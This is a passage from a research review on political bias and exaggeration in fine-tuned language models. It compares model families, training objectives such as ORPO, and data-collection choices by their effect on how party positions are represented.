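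The results for anger were steadier. The left-leaning Llama wrote more angrily about conservative politicians than about liberal ones, by 2.74 points on a ten-point scale after fine-tuning and 4.20 with prompting. For Mistral, the differences were 1.07 and 0.99. Llama's gap was larger under both methods, which makes this contrast between the models a better candidate for a family trait. However, it is a difference in tone and not necessarily in policy, since an angry sentence can express a moderate position.

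### Five families on the same parliamentary speeches

*ParliaBench* compares more families under more uniform conditions. The researchers fine-tuned five models of 6 to 9 billion parameters on British parliamentary speeches from 2015 to 2022, with the same LoRA settings and a single seed. They evaluated 27,560 generated speeches, divided equally among the tuned and untuned versions.

To measure party alignment, the experimenters used a program that turns each speech into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content and wording. They averaged the vectors for a party's real speeches, then calculated how similar each generated speech's vector was to that average. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The table also gives the effect size, which is the change in the mean divided by the typical standard deviation.

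| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Effect size | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 0.424 | 0.581 | 1.221 | 0.150 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.576 | 0.611 | 0.134 | 0.107 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.542 | 0.589 | 0.425 | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.562 | 0.573 | 0.099 | 0.114 | 0.106 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.522 | 0.506 | −0.124 | 0.131 | 0.122 |

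Party alignment improved in four of the five models. Yi's effect size was twelve times Qwen's, but Yi started with the lowest score and finished level with Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with all four between 0.573 and 0.589. The effect sizes mainly reflect how poorly each model wrote parliamentary speeches before training. One of the untuned Yi's speeches ended with a note that an AI assistant had generated it. A comparison of families should therefore use the distance from the target after training rather than the size of the improvement.

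Mistral is the exception, since its score fell slightly. It improved a little on a second measure, which compares speeches with broad positions such as centre-left instead of with parties. An automatic judge also rated its speeches as more politically appropriate after tuning. Qwen's party alignment improved, but the judge rated its speeches lower. Any claim that one of these families learns party positions and the other doesn't would therefore depend on the measure used.

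With more than 2,700 speeches per version, even Qwen's tiny improvement in *ParliaBench* is statistically significant. But the tests cover only variation between speeches from one trained model, not between training runs, so training with a second seed could change the order of the families.

The standard deviation fell in all five models, by about a third for Yi and 7% for Qwen and Mistral. *ParliaBench* treats this as a gain in reliability. It could also be a loss of variety, since real members of a party don't all speak alike. After tuning, every model except Qwen repeated more phrases across its answers to the same prompt. Comparing the spread of the models' similarity scores with the spread among real speeches would show whether the tuned models vary too little, but *ParliaBench* doesn't make this comparison.

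Party alignment can't detect overstatement either. A speech that calls for abolishing a tax uses mostly the same words as one that calls for trimming it, so both may be equally close to the party's average speech.

### What size explains

Korver and colleagues found that larger models tended to shift further when they played a role. Gemma 3 27B, Grok 2 and GPT-4.1 moved the most between their default positions and their right-wing ones. The researchers suggest that larger models reason better and so understand political ideologies better. That is plausible, but the audit includes only one size from each family, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences between families. Gemma 3 and Llama 3, for example, also differ in developer, training data and release date.

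Model size alone doesn't explain some of the audit's results. In the sentences about invented Americans, role-playing Mistral 7B had a wider gap between its left-wing and right-wing versions than Gemma 3 27B or Grok 2. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had the narrowest gap of all the role-playing models, at 1.12 points.

*Whose Side Are You On?* separates the effects of model size and family more directly, but it measures the consistency of positions, not their strength. The researchers used five multiple-choice prompts to ask models of several sizes for their views on politicians' posts, and measured how often the answers agreed.

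| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| Gemma | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
| Qwen | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |
| DeepSeek (based on Qwen) | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |

Agreement rose with each increase in size only in DeepSeek's models. Llama's improvement came entirely from its largest model, which is also from a different version. In Gemma and Qwen, the middle model was the most consistent. Gemma would therefore seem more consistent if Gemma 4B were compared with Qwen 14B, but Qwen would if Gemma 12B were compared with Qwen 7B. The differences between sizes are as large as most of the differences between families.

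### What chat training explains

For developers, the choice between a family's base model and its instruction-tuned model can matter more than the choice of family. Aldahoul and colleagues asked both versions of three models 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They ran each version ten times, reversing the answer options in half the runs. They then placed the models on a left–right scale calculated from the voters' answers, on which strong Democrats averaged −3.06.

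Among the base models, Llama 3.1 70B was at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, while Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 were close to the political centre. Instruction tuning removed most of this difference. It moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0, leaving all three near −2.75. A developer who fine-tunes the instruction-tuned versions therefore starts from roughly the same political position whichever of these three families they choose.

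Aldahoul and colleagues also report that chat training made the models more consistent. They scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and measured consistency by the variance of these scores.

| Model | Variance, base | Variance, instruction-tuned | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 | 26% | 17% |
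| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 46% | 20% |

Falcon's variance fell from 0.97 to 0.67, much as Qwen's did. For comparison, the median voter's variance was 0.79, and strong partisans averaged 0.61.

This measure of consistency contains no information beyond the share of conservative answers. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is

variance = 4p(1 − p).

The Llama base model has a variance of 4 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.77. The variance falls whenever the answers become more one-sided, so the drop in variance and the move to the left are largely the same finding. A model answering at random would also have a variance near 1, so the Qwen base model may have a real mixture of liberal and conservative positions or no stable positions at all. The difference between Llama and Qwen is also hard to interpret because this Llama model is ten times larger.

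According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), models predict and translate the texts of some European parties worse than others. This unevenness comes from their original training, and instruction tuning hardly changed it. Tuning can still change a model's answers to policy questions without improving how well it handles a party's language. For someone building a party model, the family's original training may therefore determine how well the model handles the party's language, while its chat training may determine the model's starting position on the political scale.

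Chat training also affects how often a model stays neutral. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, the share of neutral answers rose from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B and from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma 3 12B. A difference in neutrality can be mistaken for a difference in stability. Gemma's agreement between prompts fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but it hardly changed when the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers, which suggests that Gemma had become more evasive without contradicting itself more often.

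### Moderate averages and partisan positions

A single average can hide the largest differences between model families. Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each model's position on each issue, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median voter is at about 0.30. Roughly half of the models' positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

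Models differ in which issues they lean right on. Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Of the eight models the researchers examined most closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate. GPT-4o was the most consistently partisan, taking liberal positions on nearly every issue. An average over all the issues would show how far left each model is overall, but it would hide differences on individual issues, such as Mistral Large's disagreement with strong Democrats on policing.

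Models can also have similar overall leans in ordinary conversation but differ in how often they take sides. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political conversations between users and older GPT models and gave the users' questions to five newer models. A panel of three other models classified the replies. Grok 4.1 Fast had nearly the same overall lean as the original GPT models. Its liberal replies outnumbered its conservative ones by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the GPT replies. But only 66.2% of Grok's replies were neutral, compared with 80.8% of the GPT replies, and Grok gave both more liberal and more conservative replies. Grok leaned right on war and surveillance and left on criminal justice.

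A model can land to the left of the average strong Democrat without being extreme, because the survey questions allow only support or opposition. Suppose an issue has five questions, and 80% of strong Democrats give the liberal answer to each. A model that gives all five liberal answers lands to the left of the average, although many strong Democrats answer the same way. The results show that the models are one-sided on many issues, but they can't show that the models' views are stronger than those of real partisans.

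After political fine-tuning, two model families could have the same average error for a party even if one overstates the party's position on policing and the other overstates its position on climate.

### What can be credited to the family

The best evidence of a real difference between model families comes from Kamal and colleagues, because they trained four instruction-tuned models on the same datasets with the same method. The table shows the average size of the change in each model's Political Compass scores across six of their eight datasets. Three of the six are political and three are not, and together they cover classification, summarisation and conversation.

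| Model | Average change, economic axis | Average change, social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.75 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Mistral's economic score moved about nine times as far as Falcon's. Size can't explain this, since both models have about 7 billion weights, and neither can the difference between base and chat models. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because Mistral's score moved further than Falcon's on all six datasets, although Kamal and colleagues used only one training run per dataset for these scores. They trained three copies with different seeds on one dataset, but they compared the quality of the copies' summaries, not their political scores.

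The models themselves probably do differ in how easily their scores move. Mistral's scores moved a long way even when the training text had nothing to do with politics. A model like that might overshoot a party's position or drift somewhere unrelated to it. The finding doesn't extend to every kind of test, because in *ParliaBench* Mistral's party alignment changed less than that of Yi, Llama or Gemma.

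Some effects occur in several model families. When Graham and colleagues repeated their economics experiment on Gemma 3, the training again shifted the model's positions on subjects the training data didn't cover, so switching from GPT to Gemma would not avoid that problem.

None of these studies shows that one family overstates party positions more than another. Showing this would require models of the same size, several training runs for each family and the measured positions of a real party. The five-position experiment uses real politicians as its reference, but it lacks matched model sizes and published repeat runs. A developer choosing between Llama and Mistral for a party model would have to train both several times and measure the errors.

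## How training data and objectives push positions outward

When a party model overstates positions, the cause may be whose texts the developer collected, how the developer edited and selected them, or the training objective. An ablation can separate these causes. The developer trains a second model with one ingredient removed or replaced, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two models' errors. Researchers have run few such ablations for political fine-tuning, so most of the causes below are plausible but unproven. Other influences pull positions towards the centre and may be stronger. In the five-position experiment, tuning alone understated eight of the twelve positions outside the centre.

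### Candidates and frequent posters

Most political training texts come from politicians or from people who post about politics, and neither group is typical of a party's voters. Lauener and Bernhard (2026), in *Closer or More Distant?*, compared 2,394 candidates in the 2023 Swiss elections with 4,437 voters. The candidates told smartvote whether they supported closer relations with the European Union, and the voters answered a similar survey question. The table shows both groups' positions on a scale from 0 (least support) to 3 (most support). The outermost answer is firm opposition (0) for the Swiss People's Party and firm support (3) for the other five parties.

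| Party | Voters' average | Candidates' average | Voters giving the outermost answer | Candidates giving the outermost answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss People's Party (radical right) | 0.92 | 0.42 | 30% | 68% |
| FDP (centre-right) | 1.91 | 2.29 | 19% | 51% |
| The Centre | 1.90 | 2.09 | 18% | 29% |
| Green Liberals | 2.22 | 2.82 | 30% | 85% |
| Social Democrats | 2.28 | 2.62 | 36% | 68% |
| Greens | 2.25 | 2.75 | 31% | 80% |

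In all six parties, the candidates were further from the midpoint than their voters were. Fitting the candidates' averages against the voters' gives a slope of 1.73. Even with faultless training, a model that reproduced the candidates perfectly would therefore exaggerate the differences between the parties' voters by about 73%.

The voters could answer "neither nor" and the candidates could not, but this explains only part of the gap. Among People's Party voters who took a side, 35% gave the outermost answer, compared with 68% of the candidates. The candidates who won seats were more extreme still, although few of them took part in the survey. Speeches in parliament may therefore come from a more extreme group than candidates' comments do. The pattern also extends beyond Europe policy. *Perceptual accuracy, policy congruence and electoral success of candidates* (Eisner, Rosset and Varone,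 2026) compared Swiss candidates with their parties' voters on various policy proposals and again found the candidates more extreme.

Social media posts also come from an unusual group. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used national election surveys that asked Americans how often they posted about politics on Facebook and Twitter (now X). To estimate the partisan balance of the posts, he weighted respondents by how often they posted. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of Twitter posts was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, although the platform's users still leaned slightly Democratic. Random samples of posts from those two years would therefore have had very different politics, despite coming from a similar set of users.

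Törnberg also found that people post more about politics the more their warmth toward the two parties differs. This difference measures hostility rather than policy views, and someone can detest the other party and still want only a small tax cut. The finding is therefore better evidence that training posts will be angry than that they will be extreme. The surveys also have no posting data for Truth Social or Reddit, where the PoliTune models' training posts came from.

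*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) isolates the effect of the source text by training copies of Qwen3 8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, and changing nothing else. It then measures how readily each copy adopted the views of users it debated. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to left-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to right-wing users, especially radical ones. The experiment had no reference position, so it can't show whether either text made the model too extreme.

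### Rewriting records as opinions

Rewriting politicians' records as clear opinions always removes differences of degree, but it pushes the average position outward only if the new wording is blunter than most of the originals. Suppose three politicians' positions on a fuel tax are scored from −2 (abolish it) to +2 (raise it steeply). One would trim it slightly (−0.3), one would halve it (−1) and one would abolish it (−2). A program might rewrite all three records as "I oppose the fuel tax." If readers take that sentence to mean −2, the program has overstated the first two positions. If it writes "I support cutting the fuel tax" and readers take that to mean −1, it has overstated the first position and understated the third.

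Paschalides and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite politicians' statements, including records of votes and survey results, as opinions. Votes are riskier to rewrite because a member who voted reluctantly for a compromise bill may be given a sentence that supports it without reservation. But the examples in the researchers' prompt keep important conditions, such as the exception for danger to the mother's life in a call to ban abortion after 20 weeks.

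The examples also have no dates. The source website lists Joe Biden's 2007 view that women should be able to choose an abortion, but without federal funding. It also lists his 2024 promise to sign a law protecting abortion rights nationally. A model trained on both without dates may learn a mix of the two that he never held at any one time.

Language models can also change the tone of what they rewrite. *CLEAR* (2025) found that models made arguments more negative in tone, more coherent and more persuasive when rewriting them. The rewritten texts weren't necessarily negative overall, and an argument for a small tax cut can become more persuasive without calling for a larger one. The finding is a reason for developers to check rewritten training data, but it doesn't show that rewriting makes positions more extreme.

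### Selecting contradictions and forbidding compromise

With weights from −1 for neighbouring positions to 4 for opposite ends, the contradiction score that Paschalides and colleagues used to select statements for their ranking task favours combative statements most strongly at the ends of the spectrum. Suppose a replacement statement is 0.1 more likely to contradict each of the other four. The score then changes as follows:

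- Progressive-Left or Conservative-Right: 0.1 × (−1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 0.8
- Left-Wing or Right-Wing: 0.1 × (−1 − 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.3
- Center: 0.1 × (2 − 1 − 1 + 2) = 0.2

The same increase in contradiction counts four times as much at either end as in the centre. The contradiction probability is also a poor measure of how far apart two positions are. For example, "Keep the fuel tax as it is" contradicts both "Abolish the fuel tax" and "Cut the fuel tax by a tenth." An unconditional statement is probably easier to recognise as a contradiction than a hedged one, so the search may have favoured blunt wording even for moderate positions.

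Paschalides and colleagues put the instruction not to compromise in both the training and test prompts, but the answers weren't always extreme. When asked about greater social acceptance of transgender people, a Conservative-Right version of Phi-2 chose "somewhat bad for society" over "very bad" and called the matter complex.

### What the ORPO objective rewards

Let x be an ORPO training prompt, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, define the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

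L = L_SFT + λ × L_OR

L_OR = −log σ( log [ odds(y₁ | x) / odds(y₂ | x) ] )

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)).

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss, which falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable. L_OR is the preference term, and λ sets its weight. P is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words in an answer, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

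If Δ is the log of the odds ratio, the preference term equals log(1 + e^−Δ). It is 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely, 0.13 when Δ is 2 and 0.007 when Δ is 5. Separating the answers further always lowers the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

The formula does not represent how far apart the two parties are. On relations with the EU, Social Democratic candidates are 0.13 points from Green candidates and 2.20 points from People's Party candidates. But if the model gives a Green comment and a People's Party comment the same probabilities, pairing either one with the same Social Democratic comment produces the same loss. The distance affects training only indirectly. When two parties often give the same answer, that answer is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, and the effects partly cancel.

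This cancelling doesn't restore calibration, because the preference term rewards a party's distinctive answers over its typical ones. Suppose candidates answer the fuel-tax question with one word: "abolish" (−2), "lower" (−1) or "keep" (0). In one party, 30% say "abolish", 50% "lower" and 20% "keep". In the other parties, the shares are 5%, 35% and 60%. "Abolish" is six times as common inside the party as outside, while "lower" is only 1.4 times as common. The table shows the rounded shares that minimise each loss.

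| Loss | Abolish | Lower | Keep | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term only (λ = 0) | 30% | 50% | 20% | −1.10 |
| ORPO with λ = 0.1 | 32% | 49% | 19% | −1.12 |
| ORPO with λ = 1 | 42% | 43% | 16% | −1.26 |
| Preference term only | 63% | 29% | 9% | −1.54 |

The preference term pushes the party outward, and a larger λ pushes it further. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their main models. In this example the shift at 0.1 is negligible, but it could be larger with real comments. Hardly any two real comments are identical, so the cancelling works only if the model treats similar comments alike. A model that memorises individual comments can keep pushing every pair apart.

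Hong and colleagues tested ORPO's λ by training Mistral 7B on general-purpose answers with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At 0.1, the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers stayed close together. At 1, the gap between them was widest, and the model did better at role play but worse at mathematics and reasoning. Hong and colleagues suggest that a wide gap makes the model adapt too closely to the preferred answers in its training data. The test confirms that λ controls how strongly ORPO separates answers, but it didn't involve politics, so it doesn't show how much the separation changes a political position.

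Supervised training has the opposite weakness, in that it could make the parties too similar. When Hong and colleagues trained a small model only on preferred answers, the rejected answers also became more probable because the loss did not penalise them. A model trained only on Green comments could likewise become more likely to produce other parties' comments, which share much of the same vocabulary. Developers add a preference term to counter this effect.

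### ORPO and 100,000 Swiss comments

The best-known political use of ORPO is *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, a 2024 study by Stammbach and colleagues. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on comments that candidates wrote on smartvote for the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections. The training set had 92,986 comments on 203 political questions. They kept another 14 questions, all new in 2023, for development and testing.

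Each prompt named a party, a language and a question. The preferred answer was a comment on that question by a candidate of the named party. The rejected answer was a comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate of any other party. The method therefore treated parties with similar positions to the named party the same as parties directly opposed to it.

Stammbach and colleagues first measured how many words a model's answers for different parties had in common. ChatGPT gave nearly the same progressive answer for every party. On equal opportunities in education, it called for the state to do more even when answering for the right-wing People's Party. The ORPO model instead wrote for that party, "Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution." Its overlap between parties was 0.24, about half of ChatGPT's. The researchers did not calculate the overlap for the real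 comments, so 0.24 could be either too low or too high.

They also used MAUVE, a score that compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and approaches 1 as the two become indistinguishable.

| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, prompt only | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, supervised training | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, with examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
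| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

ORPO's lead over supervised training is far larger than the margins of error, but the preference term may not account for all of it. Stammbach and colleagues took the settings for the two methods from different published recipes and didn't tune either. MAUVE scores depend on style and length as well as content, and they reported only one score per model for all parties together, so the scores can't show whether any party's position was too strong.

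The human evaluation comes closer to that question. An annotator with a degree in political science saw pairs of answers from different models, along with real comments, and chose the answer that better represented the party. The ORPO model won about 60% of its comparisons overall, including 60% of the 35 decided on accuracy but only 44% of the 27 decided on nuance.

We would expect this pattern if ORPO makes answers more distinctive and less qualified, but the numbers are small, and chance could easily produce either result (21 wins out of 35 and 12 out of 27). An answer can also lack nuance without overstating a position. For the FDP, the model answered the education question with "The cantons are responsible for providing schools," which leaves out a great deal but isn't extreme.

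### How training loses spread

In the fuel-tax example, supervised training alone reproduced the candidates' real shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, so in theory the supervised loss preserves the spread of positions. But a model sees few examples of unusual opinions on any one question, so it may learn the common answers well and the rare ones poorly. The way developers generate answers can remove the remaining variety. Paschalides and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so their models always chose the most probable next word.

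Losing spread in this way can itself push a party's position outward. Among the Swiss candidates, the outermost answer on the EU was the most common one in every party except The Centre. Suppose a model learned the FDP candidates' answers perfectly but always gave the most probable one. It would answer with firm support and score 3, while the candidates' real average is 2.29. For The Centre, the same model would choose "rather yes" and score 2, slightly more moderate than the real 2.09.

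Preference training may narrow the answers further. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 general instructions and measured their similarity (1 means identical in content). For Phi-2, answers to the same instruction had an average similarity of 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO, while answers to different instructions averaged 0.52 after ORPO and 0.60 after DPO. If each instruction named a party, the same pattern would mean sharper differences between parties and more uniform answers within each one. It could also explain how the Swiss model's high MAUVE score is compatible with a loss of spread, since answers can vary more overall while being uniform for each party.

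### Ablations for each cause

Researchers have directly compared only different source texts, different values of the weight λ, and ORPO with DPO, and none of those comparisons measured the strength of a party's position. The other causes are only plausible. Paschalides and colleagues used rewriting, contradiction-based selection and the no-compromise prompt together and didn't remove any of them, so their results can't show what each contributed.

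| Possible cause | Evidence from ablation | Ablation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Untypical speakers | Changing the source text reversed a model's leaning | Train on politicians' texts and on the same amount of text by the party's ordinary voters, covering the same topics, and compare both models with a voter survey |
| Rewriting | None | Train on the original statements and on the rewritten versions, after human coders have rated the strength of both |
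| Selection for contradiction | None | Replace the selected sets with the same number of random sets on the same topics |
| No-compromise prompt | None | Train with and without the instruction, and test each model both ways |
| ORPO's preference term | A larger λ separated general-purpose answers more strongly | Train with λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, keeping the data, learning rate and number of passes the same |
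| Loss of spread in training | ORPO gave more uniform answers than DPO to general instructions | Vary the number of passes through the data, draw many answers at a fixed temperature above 0, and compare their spread with real candidates' answers |

Every version of the model needs the same test prompts, because Kamal and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on political scores depends on the prompt. The main questions should cover topics in the training data. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also shift answers on topics outside it.

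Removing one ingredient at a time can miss causes that depend on each other. Rewriting, for example, may turn neutral records into the blunt opinions that a search for contradictions then selects. To test the two together, a developer would train four versions of the model, covering both steps, each step alone, and neither. With five seeds per version, each party would need 20 training runs.

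## How associations already in the model push positions outward

A party model starts from a language model already trained on many descriptions of parties in news reports, jokes and opponents' attacks. These descriptions tend to emphasize what sets a party apart. Naming a party in a prompt, or fine-tuning on a few texts that resemble its style, can lead the model to reproduce the resulting stereotype instead of the party's measured positions. The model can therefore overstate a position that the fine-tuning data presented accurately, or take positions on subjects that the data never mentioned.

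### Distinctive answers and typical answers

People tend to overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait is rare elsewhere. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, for example, but fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, so many people imagine that most of the Irish are redheads. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the representativeness heuristic. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether language models make similar errors about American parties. They define how representative an answer a is of Republicans as

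R(a) = P(a | Republican) / P(a | Democrat).

The most representative answer is not always the most common one. In the earlier fuel-tax example, "lower" was the party's most common answer, but "abolish" was its most distinctive one. A model that always gave the most representative answer would score −2, while the party's real average was −1.1. ORPO's preference term rewards the same kind of ratio, so it could add to an exaggeration the model has already learned.

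Jeoung and colleagues measure exaggeration with a number γ, defined by

predicted Republican mean = (1 + γ) × real Republican mean − γ × real Democratic mean.

Rearranging the formula shows what γ measures:

γ = (predicted Republican mean − real Republican mean) / (real Republican mean − real Democratic mean).

γ is the model's error as a fraction of the real gap between the parties. If Democrats average 3 and Republicans 5 on a seven-point scale, a model that puts Republicans at 6 has a γ of 0.5. A negative γ means the model moves Republicans towards Democrats.

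A second formula is meant to show whether representative answers cause the exaggeration:

predicted Republican mean = real Republican mean + ε × (T − 1).

T is the share of Republicans who give one of the two most representative Republican answers, divided by the share of Democrats who do. If 40% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats give one of those answers, T is 4. Jeoung and colleagues interpret a positive ε as a sign of the heuristic, and they found one in most of the models they tested. But T is never below 1, so on any single question ε is positive whenever the model places Republicans too far right, whatever the reason. It would be better evidence if models exaggerated more on questions where T is larger.

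### Tests on American surveys

The election data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Jeoung and colleagues chose ten questions, nine of them with seven-point scales, such as one running from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). They treated where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on each scale as the real positions. Respondents also placed the two parties on the scales, and six models did the same. For moral attitudes, the researchers used 919 people's answers to a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

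| | γ, election survey | γ, moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| People's own estimates | 0.44 | No data |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |

On the election survey, people exaggerated the Republican position and every model exaggerated it more. On the moral questionnaire, Llama 3 8B, unlike the other models, understated how much Republicans care about several moral concerns, particularly authority, loyalty and purity.

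The size of the exaggeration is uncertain because voters placed themselves while the models placed the parties. Politicians are often further from the centre than their voters, as the Swiss candidates were on Europe, so a model that placed Republican politicians correctly could still have a positive γ. Comparing models with people avoids this problem, since both answered the same question. But the results varied widely between questions. Llama 3 8B's average of 0.59 has a standard deviation of 2.19, so its small lead over people is weak evidence that it exaggerates more than they do. The leads of GPT-3.5 and Gemini are more convincing.

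Even those two averages need careful interpretation. In the example with Democrats at 3 and Republicans at 5, a γ of 1.66 would put Republicans at 8.3 on a scale that ends at 7. The high averages must therefore come partly from questions on which the parties' voters are close together, where a small error produces a large γ.

A third measure, κ, gives a different ranking. It is based on the answer that is most representative in the model's output. κ is the ratio of that answer's frequency for Republicans to its frequency for Democrats, divided by the share of real Republicans who give it. On the election survey, κ was 115 for GPT-4 and about 11 for Llama 3 8B and Qwen, compared with 18 for the voters' real answers. By this measure, two of the six models didn't exaggerate. But κ becomes enormous if a model almost never gives the answer for Democrats, so γ is the better guide to how far a position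 has moved. Jeoung and colleagues used κ mainly to test prompts designed to reduce stereotyping, and the prompts lowered κ in most cases.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* offers a cleaner comparison with much newer models. Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-6.1-Sol role-played real respondents to three American surveys, using each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, so there was no mismatch between parties and voters. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as the real ones. Comparing two separate samples of real people gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.09, so chance can't explain the difference.

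Party membership also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Correlations between answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong. We would expect this if a party label leads the model to produce a complete set of opinions, whereas many real voters combine positions from both sides. The problem persists in newer models. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest figures, but it answered all of a person's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

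### More information about a user, more exaggeration

Telling the model more about the individual might replace the stereotype. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tried this with 1,186 users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. They had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families reply to posts that the users had answered. In one condition, the prompt contained only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In the other, it contained the user's name, profile text and 30 of their posts.

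A program classified each reply as pro-Republican, pro-Democratic or neutral. When DeepSeek was given only a user's political leaning, about 45% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican. When it was also given the users' posts, 95% were. For neutral users, adding the posts reduced the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. The posts made DeepSeek better at identifying a user's side but worse at reproducing how often the user took no side.

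Nudo and colleagues compare models and users with a consistency score from 0 to 1. A reply that matches the user's leaning counts as 1 and a neutral reply as 0.5, so a Republican whose replies are 60% pro-Republican and 40% neutral scores 0.8. A model that always replies with pro-Republican slogans scores 1, but it is more partisan than that user, so the target is the real user's score rather than the highest one. When given only a user's leaning, most models scored below the real Republican users, except the larger Gemini and Mistral models. When given the users' posts, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models wrote much more partisan replies than the users had, and the larger Gemini model came closest to the users.

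The exaggeration extended to style. About 87% of the users' replies had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and slogans such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. About 5% of the users' replies were toxic. The Gemini models exceeded that rate when given the users' posts, although all the models were rarely toxic without them.

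Nudo and colleagues report that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, though the imbalance was sometimes small, as in DeepSeek's hashtags. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a larger difference on a question about vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, and two other models also did worse for Republicans. Claude's predictions were the most skewed towards scepticism, which fits a stereotype of Republicans as opponents of vaccines.

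Part of the exaggeration on X may come from the study's design. The 30 posts were all political, so they made each user look more political than a full record would have, and the 100-character limit on replies left little room for qualifications. The classifier also counted how often replies took sides, not how strong their policy positions were, so a reply endorsing a candidate counted the same as one demanding a radical policy. The study is therefore strong evidence that models exaggerate partisanship but weaker evidence that they exaggerate policy positions.

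### From economics answers to opinions on crime

Fine-tuning can evoke a stereotype even when the training data contains no party labels. Graham and colleagues excluded parties and politicians from their data. To train their economics models, they had Claude Opus 4 write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each of 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answers stressed incentives and the costs of regulation, while the left-leaning answers stressed market failures and inequality. They trained two other models on 100 short conversations about music, in which the answers favoured country for one model and pop, indie and hip-hop for the other. The researchers reviewed every answer, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

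They measured how far the effects spread by asking the tuned and original GPT-4.1 about ten subjects, including criminal justice, health and education. The original GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, scoring every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p on subject k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = average score of the tuned model − average score of the original model.

*Breadth* is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Both the right-leaning and the left-leaning economics models shifted significantly on all ten subjects. On a control set of 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills, they shifted by only −0.02 and +0.05. The music models also shifted on all ten subjects.

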